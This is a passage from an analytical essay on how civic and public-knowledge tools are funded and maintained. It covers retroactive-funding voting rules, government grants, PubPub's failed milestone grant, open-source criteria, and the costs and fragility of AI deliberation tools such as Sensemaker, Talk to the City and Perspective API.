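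Optimism tried three voting rules in its first four funding rounds. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found ways to manipulate each one. The Optimism Foundation partly funded the study.

| Rule | How voters could manipulate it |
|---|---|
| Square root of each vote | Two voters with 100 tokens each would give their favourites √100 = 10 points. If each splits the tokens equally between both favourites, each project gets √50 + √50, or about 14 |
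| Average of the votes cast | Opponents who would have abstained can vote for a tiny amount. Five such votes added to 20 real ones reduce the average by a fifth |
| Median of the votes cast | If five people vote for 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens, the median is 30. Two tiny votes from opponents reduce it to 20 |

Counting abstentions as zero would prevent the trick with averages but hurt specialised projects that few voters feel able to judge. The median protects against a few extreme votes, but it makes the rewards more equal. dwddao and colleagues point out that rules allowing larger differences between rewards convey more information but are easier to manipulate.

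Retroactive funding is attractive for maintenance because a tool that has been used for years has a track record to assess. Meedan could, for example, point to the number of people who use Check's tiplines. But usage figures don't measure whether a tool improves judgement, and forecasters had trouble naming decisions that their work had improved. Voters would also see little evidence of the value of a security repair that prevents a disaster.

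Optimism has a commercial reason to reward software that makes its network more useful. No comparable funder has promised to pay for better public knowledge. Without such a promise from a funder they trust, developers would be working for a reward that may never come.

### When the state pays

Governments can pay for public goods without persuading each beneficiary to contribute, which is how states solve the free-rider problem in Olson's account. CIVICUS's *From Platforms to Commons* says public funding offers scale and durability but is "vulnerable to political change or budget cycles."

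Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which began in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund, pays to maintain open-source components that many other programs use. It looks for software that is widely used, important and short of support. In 2023, for example, it committed €875,000 to the OpenJS Foundation, the successor to the Node.js Foundation. That was more than one and a half times what Polis spent in 2024.

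A finished application like Polis is a poor fit for a fund that supports shared components, but the software libraries it uses could qualify. Funding those libraries would slightly reduce the work of Polis's programmers, but it wouldn't pay for Polis's servers or for anyone to moderate a discussion.

European plans are broader. According to Krewer and Warso, 19 EU countries adopted a report in July 2022 that presented digital commons as a way to make Europe less dependent on large technology companies. The report acknowledged that governments can enclose shared resources too, and proposed that public bodies, citizens and companies govern them together. The EU's Next Generation Internet programme has supported open, decentralised software with similar aims.

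The danger of political control depends on what the tool does. A minister has little to gain from interfering with a software library that handles dates or draws maps, but has a strong reason to pressure a service that checks the minister's speeches. Even without an order, a fact-checker whose grant is due for renewal may choose to check someone else's speeches. Opponents can also dismiss its findings as government propaganda, even if it has kept its independence.

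Funding shared tools and standards would be safer than funding verdicts. A government could pay to maintain the ClaimReview standard, the code that groups Polis votes, or translation tools for tiplines without having any role in deciding which claims are false. If it does fund a fact-checker directly, an independent panel and a grant that runs past the next election would make it harder to pressure the fact-checker. Several governments could also share the cost, so that no single one could close the service by withdrawing its money.

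These measures can't protect a budget that a new government wants to abolish, as the closure of the American aid agency USAID showed.

### How a milestone grant failed

A milestone grant pays in stages as the recipient meets agreed targets. This protects the funder from paying for work that never appears, but the recipient has to hire people before it knows whether the next payment will arrive.

Knowledge Futures' *Not Enough* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the nonprofit tried to fund PubPub, its open-source software for academic publishing. The nonprofit first asked organisations that valued PubPub to become paying members. After two years, it concluded that most groups using the free service couldn't afford to support it, while those with money wanted custom features that PubPub didn't have.

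Knowledge Futures responded with a new version, PubPub Platform. Wealthier customers would pay for custom sites, and their payments would help cover hosting for everyone else. A funder promised generous support for three years, and Knowledge Futures hired staff relying on that promise.

The account describes what happened next:

1. In the summer of 2024 Knowledge Futures reported good results and expected the second half of the grant.
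2. After five months of negotiation, the funder gave it a small amount of temporary money and set new targets. These included moving one affiliate to the new platform within months, ahead of other users, and bringing in much more revenue.
3. Knowledge Futures met the targets in the first quarter of 2025.
4. After two more months, nearly a year later than originally planned, the funder decided not to pay the second half.

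In June 2025 Knowledge Futures laid off many of its staff. It announced that it would stop hosting the new platform at the end of that year, although users could run their own copies. It would close the older service, PubPub Legacy, on 31 December 2026. It promised tools for exporting content and a permanent archive.

Knowledge Futures' account doesn't name the funder or include the funder's side, so it may leave out reasons for the refusal. Whatever the reasons were, the delay did harm, because an early refusal would have left the nonprofit with more money and time to find another funder. Knowledge Futures calls its reliance on one funder its critical mistake, though it adds that the grant was meant to free it from spending time on fundraising.

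It handled the closure better than most. It set aside enough money to give PubPub Legacy's users 18 months to leave, and an earlier funder helped it avoid an immediate shutdown. A grant agreement could provide for a closure from the start by reserving a final payment for it and setting a date by which the funder must decide on the next stage. An outsider could judge whether the recipient had met its targets, so that the funder couldn't keep adding new ones.

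Many projects rely on a few funders because they have little choice. Mastodon, a nonprofit social network, received €2.2 million in 2024, four times as much as the year before, but most of it came from one donor, according to *Building with love, and paying for it*. Fewer than 1 per cent of Mastodon's users donate, and by the essay's estimate, donations from 5 per cent would exceed the network's entire 2024 income.

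Project grants can also leave nobody in charge of upkeep between projects. OpenRefine, a free program for cleaning messy data, set a basic budget of about $50,000 for 2026, with no money for a developer. Its *2026 Funding Update and Budget Direction* says the project will probably depend on grants with set milestones and would hire programmers after securing the money. If a serious fault appeared before then, volunteers would have to fix it.

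### Should funders ask for open source instead?

Vitalik Buterin has since argued, in *We should talk less about public goods funding* (2025), that funders should talk less about "public goods". He complains that almost any project can claim the label, including commercial ones with their own tokens, and that people also use it to mean whatever a government provides. He thinks this vagueness helps insiders who are good at making their work sound worthy.

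Buterin recommends that funders ask for open source, which has had a clear definition for decades. A funder can tell from a project's licence whether it qualifies. Most open-source code is also a public good. Buterin doesn't think every open project deserves money, so funders would still have to choose the most valuable ones.

Optimism's voters had a similar argument in 2023. Some wanted to give nothing to closed software. Cuesta Cañada pointed out that a strict definition of public goods would exclude every hosted service, however useful, and preferred to reward the benefit a project produced.

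Hosted services are the main difficulty for Buterin's proposal here. He partly anticipates this by suggesting two further tests for applications that many people use together. The walkaway test is whether an application would keep working if its developers disappeared, and the insider attack test is how much damage the people running it could do. Four of the tools do quite differently on these tests than when judged on openness alone.

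| Tool | Is the code open? | If the operator walked away | What a dishonest insider could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Notes | Yes | The notes would lose their place under posts | Choose which volunteers may rate notes |
| Metaculus | Yes | A copy would start without forecasters | Settle questions wrongly |
| Polis | Yes | Agencies with their own copies could continue, but free hosting would end | Hide statements on the hosted site |
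| Full Fact's AI tools | Mostly not | Users would depend on a new owner | Change which claims the tools pick out |

A funder that judged software only by its licence would accept Community Notes, even though one company can switch it off, and reject Full Fact's tools, which a charity provides to fact-checkers in 14 countries. It could also pay for open code that hardly anyone uses, such as Full Fact's neglected WordPress plugin.

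Buterin's rule works best as a minimum condition. Open code lets others continue the work, and a grant-funded project can easily promise to provide it. The walkaway test is more demanding and more useful for a tool that people rely on to judge what is true. A funder could ask the applicant to show that an outside group can restore the service from a recent copy of its code and public data, and to say who would pay for the servers in the first year.

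## What does this record imply for AI tools meant to help groups reason?

AI tools can summarise what thousands of people think, draft statements that opponents might accept, and look for mistakes in an argument. Like Wikipedia and Polis, they need money, maintenance, contributors and governance that people accept. They also need a language model, which usually belongs to a company that can change it, withdraw it or raise its price. Most of these tools are a few years old, so the history of older software is some of the best evidence of how long they will last.

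### What the tools do and who pays for them

Sensemaker, from Google's unit Jigsaw, summarises large collections of public comments. The current version works roughly like this:

1. An organiser runs a survey with open questions, and an AI interviewer can ask follow-up questions.
2. A language model finds the main topics, sorts the answers by topic and picks out quotations.
3. A scoring program ranks the quotations on qualities such as reasoning and curiosity, so that readers see the most constructive ones first.
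4. The model summarises each opinion, combines those summaries by topic, and then writes an overview.
5. It can also draft new proposals and predict which ones participants would support. Jigsaw calls this a simulated jury and suggests testing the winners in a later poll of real people.

An earlier version of Jigsaw's software sorted and summarised residents' ideas after the Polis consultation in Bowling Green. Jigsaw describes itself as an incubator within Google, so Google has paid for the work. The code is open, but Jigsaw describes it on the project's front page as "not actively maintained" and offers it mainly as inspiration for other projects.

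Talk to the City, from the nonprofit AI Objectives Institute, also turns comments into a report organised by topic. It has depended on grants. Future of Life Institute's *AI Objectives Institute* (2023) records $500,000 for Talk to the City and a second project, and the same funder later paid for work with labour unions, according to its *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* page. Smaller sums came from programmes like the one in Metagov's *RFP* (2024), which divided about $200,000 among 14 deliberation tools, an average of about $14,000 each.

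Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is meant to mediate between people who disagree. They write down their opinions, and a language model drafts several statements for the whole group. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system chooses the one with the broadest predicted support. The participants criticise it, and the first model revises it. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) describes a public event where two of the system's developers discussed whether AI could mediate in ways that human facilitators cannot.

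Other tools review arguments. RoastMyPost, for example, uses language models to look for errors in essays and blog posts. It comes from QURI, a nonprofit that stopped developing new software in 2026.

| Tool | Who has paid | Is the code open? | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensemaker | Google | Yes | Jigsaw no longer actively maintains it |
| Talk to the City | Charitable grants | Yes | The institute offers a hosted version |
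| Habermas Machine | Google DeepMind | The study's code and data are, but the original language model is not | A research prototype |
| RoastMyPost | QURI's donors | Yes | Hosting and security updates, but no major changes |

None of these tools has a steady income like Wikipedia's, and newer projects are also starting on short grants. The Packard Foundation's *The Change Org Charitable Foundation* (2026) lists $250,000 over 12 months for an AI tool to summarise citizens' assemblies. Shortly before it closed its forecasting fund, Coefficient Giving planned to fund fact-checkers and argument analysers for six months to two years. Such grants last long enough to build a tool and find its first users, but someone else must then pay the yearly cost of keeping it running.

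### What each answer costs

Showing someone an existing web page costs very little. The Wikimedia Foundation spends about $3.5 million a year on hosting and serves roughly 508 million human page views a day, so one cent pays for about 500 page views. (This leaves out its own servers and its engineers.)

An AI tool has to compute each new answer, and the cost of this, called the inference cost, rises with use. A free service that answers a million questions a month at a cost of one cent each would pay $120,000 a year. That would have added more than a fifth to Polis's spending in 2024. If use grew tenfold, the service would pay $1.2 million a year, but its grants would stay the same size.

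The actual price depends heavily on the model. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. Suppose each question comes with enough background to make 2,000 tokens, and each answer takes 500. Cosla's *Sensemaking by Jigsaw*, an independent version of Sensemaker, uses two Google models by default for its simulated juries and proposals. At Google's 2025 list prices, they would cost:

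| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost per question | A million questions a month, for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $0.10 | $0.40 | 0.04 cents | $4,800 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $1.25 | $10.00 | 0.75 cents | $90,000 |

The true cost of the stronger model would be higher, because Google also charges for the text the model generates while reasoning. One cent is therefore a realistic estimate for questions that need a strong model, but far too high for simple sorting.

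Summarising a consultation is cheap even with the stronger model. Suppose residents submit 4,000 ideas of 50 tokens each, and the software reads all of them 20 times and writes 200,000 tokens of notes and summaries. Reading would cost $5 and writing $2. A simulated jury needs more computing because it predicts what each participant thinks of each proposal, which means 100,000 predictions for 1,000 participants and 100 proposals. Requesting each prediction separately, with as much text as in the table, would cost $40 with the cheaper model or $750 with the stronger one.

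Conversations cost more than their length suggests, because the model normally rereads everything so far before each reply. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes an AI interview run by Team Mirai, a Japanese political party, in which the participant replied about two dozen times. If each exchange added 200 tokens, the conversation would be 4,800 tokens long, but the model would have read 60,000 by the end, at a cost of only 7.5 cents with the stronger model. The party had held more than 8,200 interviews by December 2025. If all of them were that long, the model's reading would have cost about $600 in total.

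So heavy use is unlikely to bankrupt a city that runs a month-long consultation. The financial risk is greater for a service that anyone can use at any time for any question, such as a free fact-checking chatbot.

The price of using an AI model of a given ability has fallen quickly, but if the price halves while use doubles, the bill stays the same. Users also come to expect the quality of the newest models, and many tools now make several calls to a model for each answer, both of which add to the bill.

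Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, let an operator pay a fixed bill instead of one that rises with use. If a suitable server costs $2 an hour to rent, running it all year costs about $17,500, which is more than three times the Flash-Lite bill in the table but less than a fifth of the Pro one. When more people arrive than the server can handle, some have to wait, but the operator owes nothing extra. Small projects can also pay by the token for open-weight models hosted by other companies. Since several companies can offer the same model, no single supplier can dictate the price.

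### Why QURI stopped building

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) builds software for people making careful estimates from uncertain information. Ozzie Gooen started it in 2019, and in the year before it moved into maintenance mode, he was mainly the only person working on it. He described the future of its tools in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*.

| Tool | What it is | Future |
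|---|---|---|
| Guesstimate | A spreadsheet that calculates with ranges instead of single numbers | Continues |
| Squiggle Hub | A site for sharing estimates written in QURI's own programming language | Continues |
| RoastMyPost | AI reviews of essays and posts | Continues |
| Foretold | A forecasting platform | Ends |
| Metaforecast | A search engine for forecasts on other sites | Ends |

The two tools QURI is ending had already been out of operation for some time. For the others, it will pay for hosting, apply security updates and review outsiders' contributions when it can. A couple of part-time contractors will stay, and Gooen will remain president of the board.

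QURI has been promised enough money to cover servers, software upkeep, legal work and bookkeeping for at least four years. Gooen said he wasn't worried, because Guesstimate and Squiggle are cheap and fairly simple to run, and he expected the costs to fall. He didn't say the same of RoastMyPost, which is harder to keep running unattended because it needs a language model for every review.

Gooen gave several reasons for stopping. He had felt "particularly constrained by compute budgets", though he didn't say which work had suffered. He had also become more concerned that powerful AI might arrive soon, and he accepted an offer to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind.

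QURI had also struggled to get funding. It had mostly asked for much less than $1 million, one year at a time. The FTX Future Fund and later Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund had taken an interest in its kind of work, but Gooen wrote that "both closed fairly quickly". Most other donors in effective altruism had moved to areas such as technical AI safety and biological risks. He had considered running the tools as a business, but the market was small, and he was less sure of their value to companies now that language models were much more capable.

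One commenter offered to take over QURI with about $1 million over two years. Gooen was willing to help but saw little to hand over beyond a brand and a niche community that knew its history. QURI had no staff, and he didn't see much advantage in taking it over instead of starting a new organisation.

This is a fairly good result for people who already use Guesstimate. Four years is slightly longer than Polis's savings would have lasted at the end of 2024, and QURI arranged the money before its only full-time employee left. The result is worse for anyone who hoped QURI would keep improving its AI tools, since a review tool that never changes will soon compare poorly with the latest general chatbot.

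### When the model changes or disappears

Jigsaw's Perspective API shows what can happen to people who rely on an AI service that someone else owns. Since 2017 it has scored comments from 0 to 1 for toxicity, roughly how rude or disrespectful they are. It was free and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will end on 31 December 2026 and that users will get no direct help moving to another tool.

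Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 research papers that had used or studied the service. Most worryingly, they report that Jigsaw had retrained the model before the closure was announced, without giving users version numbers or a list of changes. When other researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts, about 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 had changed the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49 per cent. The ranking of 37 language models in a well-known benchmark also changed.

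A city that summarised public comments every year could have the same problem. If support for a new tram line seemed to fall by half, officials would need to know whether residents had changed their minds or the supplier had changed its model.

Making the model replaceable solves part of this. The first version of Sensemaker could use any model in Google's cloud catalogue, according to Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation*, while the current instructions require a key to Google's Gemini. Because the code is open, Cosla could add support for models from OpenAI, Mistral and OpenRouter, a service that connects to many suppliers, without asking Jigsaw. Cosla's version also lets organisers rank quotations with either Perspective or a language model, and only the language model option will work after Perspective closes.

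A replacement model may still give different answers, so an operator could keep a few hundred hand-sorted comments and run both models on them before switching. It should also record which model and instructions produced each published report. An open-weight model is safer here because the operator can keep the exact version as long as it has a computer that can run it.

### Does AI make upkeep cheaper?

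Coding agents can do much of the routine work that donors have neglected, such as updating the libraries a program uses, writing tests and fixing simple bugs. Team Mirai's small group of engineers relies heavily on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and has released several public tools. Anno still leads the engineering on some of these tools while serving in Japan's upper house. Coding agents could make a large difference to a project like OpenRefine, whose basic budget has no money for a developer.

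But AI can also give maintainers more work. People use it to search code for security flaws, and a volunteer who receives a hundred reports at once has to decide which are real and urgent before fixing any.

Suppose a maintainer used to fix ten flaws a year and spent four hours on each. If an agent now writes the repairs, she may need only an hour to check each one. But if AI also finds 50 flaws a year, her workload rises from 40 hours a year to 50. She can let the agent approve its own repairs, but then no one else has checked code that thousands of people rely on.

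Team Mirai had a similar problem with ideas from the public. It gave people a chatbot that turned their comments into proposed changes to its manifesto. The party received about 9,700 proposals, 98 per cent of them through the chatbot, and accepted 348. Going by Schneier and Sanders's figures, it accepted about 2 per cent of the chatbot's proposals and most of the 200 or so that people filed themselves. The chatbot still supplied more than half of the accepted changes, so it was worth having, but someone had to deal with more than 9,000 proposals the party didn't use.

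AI probably makes it cheaper to keep a small, simple program running, as Gooen expects for Guesstimate. The saving is less certain for a tool built on AI models, because its maintainers also have to follow suppliers' price changes, test new models and replace retired ones.

### Saving the data and checking the results

Exportable data has proved useful whenever a service has closed or faltered. Red-dwarf, the independent version of Polis's calculations, can analyse any conversation that someone has saved. Metagov's deliberation grants required each tool to publish and import data in a simple file format. With Perspective, outsiders had to save the data. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so that researchers can still compare new tools with it.

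An AI tool should save the comments, the final report, and the links between them, because readers need those links to check whether the report is fair. The first version of Sensemaker cited the statements behind its claims about common ground, so readers could look up the wording and the votes. Privacy limits how much a tool can publish, especially when people have told an AI interviewer about their health or politics. Hartmann and colleagues dealt with a simpler case by releasing scores and record numbers without the original texts.

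People also need to check the results. Sensemaker can have the model check its own sorting, which may catch careless mistakes, but the model may misinterpret sarcasm or a local dialect both times. Hartmann and colleagues describe a larger version of this problem, in which researchers used Perspective both to label training data for new systems and to grade those systems. This hid any errors that Perspective and the new systems shared.

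A human check can be small. If an organiser finds that the model put 10 of 200 randomly drawn comments under the wrong topic, the estimated error rate is 5 per cent, and the true rate is probably between 2 and 9 per cent. At a minute per comment, the check takes less than three and a half hours. People from opposing sides should do it together, for the same reason that Community Notes needs raters who usually disagree.

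Human judgement is even more necessary with simulated juries and the Habermas Machine, because both predict what people will accept. A final vote by the real participants takes almost no computing and lets the group reject a statement that the software wrongly predicted everyone would like. Jigsaw's suggestion of a follow-up poll is sensible, though organisers short of money may skip it.

### Charging heavy users

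AI tools have a stronger reason than Wikipedia to charge heavy users, because each extra answer costs them money. Suppose a service gets a million questions a month, each costing one cent to answer, and ten large organisations ask 80 per cent of them. Charging those organisations 1.25 cents per question would bring in $10,000 a month, enough to pay for everyone's answers.

The ten organisations could avoid the extra quarter of a cent by running the open code themselves and paying the model's supplier directly, so the service would have to offer them something more, such as reliability, support or help interpreting the results. Wikimedia Enterprise has sold free content this way, but PubPub's makers found that such extras cost money to build before any customers pay for them.

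Sensemaker makes each organiser supply an API key from a model provider and pay that provider's bill, so its popularity costs Jigsaw almost nothing. This suits a city with a technical department, but a tenants' group may have nobody who can install the software. A fairer version would give every group a small free allowance and ask for payment or a key only above it. The allowance would also limit how much each group could cost the operator.

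### Paying for the end in advance

The closures differ mainly in how much time and help users got. Knowledge Futures saved enough to give PubPub's users 18 months, and QURI has four years of upkeep for the tools it is keeping. Jigsaw set an end date for Perspective but offered no help with moving, although Google could have afforded it far more easily than either nonprofit. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the old models and the instructions it gave its data labellers, or to hand the project to a group that can maintain it. Meta did something similar in 2022, when it transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the nonprofit MLCommons.

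A small tool doesn't need a large reserve. If basic hosting and updates cost $6,000 a year, a tenth of a $250,000 grant would pay for about four years of them. The money must be separate from the operating budget, or the project will probably spend it on salaries while trying to survive. The plan should also say who will hold the data and when the tool will stop accepting new consultations. Spending on inference needs a firm cap while the tool is running on the reserve, since a surge in use could otherwise exhaust the money in a few weeks.

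### Could groups build a new tool each time?

Lasting projects may be unnecessary if an AI agent can write a program in an afternoon. A city could generate a tool to summarize one consultation, publish the code and results, and then discard the tool. *Tools for you & your community*, a May 2026 directory of small civic tools, recommends one workflow built on Claude: "Do this instead of platforms or paid-for tools."

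Some evidence supports this view. Jigsaw gave falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason for closing Perspective. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a discussion among people who run online forums, one participant says that customers already use general language models for the same job and can adapt them to each community. Another had found an older model inadequate and still relied on Perspective, but newer models may well have solved that problem. Disposable software suits short consultations particularly well because most don't need a permanent account or website.

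Reusing old code can also be quicker than preserving the original project. In March 2025, Anno's Digital Democracy 2030 project released Kouchou-AI, a tool for Japanese politicians and local governments. It uses parts of Talk to the City and adds a way to find dense clusters of similar opinions (Nishio, 2025, *public information AI*). Kouchou-AI's users would still have a working tool if Talk to the City closed.

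But this field has had plenty of new software for years. *Awesome Polis*, a community directory, lists dozens of add-ons, experiments and imitations of Polis, and one Finnish hackathon in November 2024 produced 28 projects on digital democracy. Few of them seem to have become services that a public body could rely on. AI has mostly made it easier to build prototypes, which was already fairly easy.

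Data, trust and communities take longer to replace than software, which would hinder anyone copying Metaculus or Community Notes. For example, residents who distrust the mayor have little reason to believe a summary from a program the mayor's office generated last week, but they may accept one from an independent operator whose earlier reports they could check.

Taiwan's experience also suggests that working software isn't enough. After visiting the country, Anno reported that use of Join, the government's participation site, had shrunk. Audrey Tang, its best-known champion, had left the government, and Join had lost its engineering support. This is one visitor's account, and Anno was developing his own tools. He concluded that such tools should work without a charismatic leader, and that people would tire of taking part unless they saw politicians act on their input. An AI agent could have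 done some of the lost engineers' work, but it couldn't have made politicians respond to the public.

The argument for disposable tools is therefore strongest for the code that sorts and summarises comments. A city that uses a new program every year can still keep the same archive, hand-sorted test comments and independent group to check the results. These cost much less to maintain than a full platform, but somebody has to take responsibility for them and pay for them between consultations, when project grants have usually ended.
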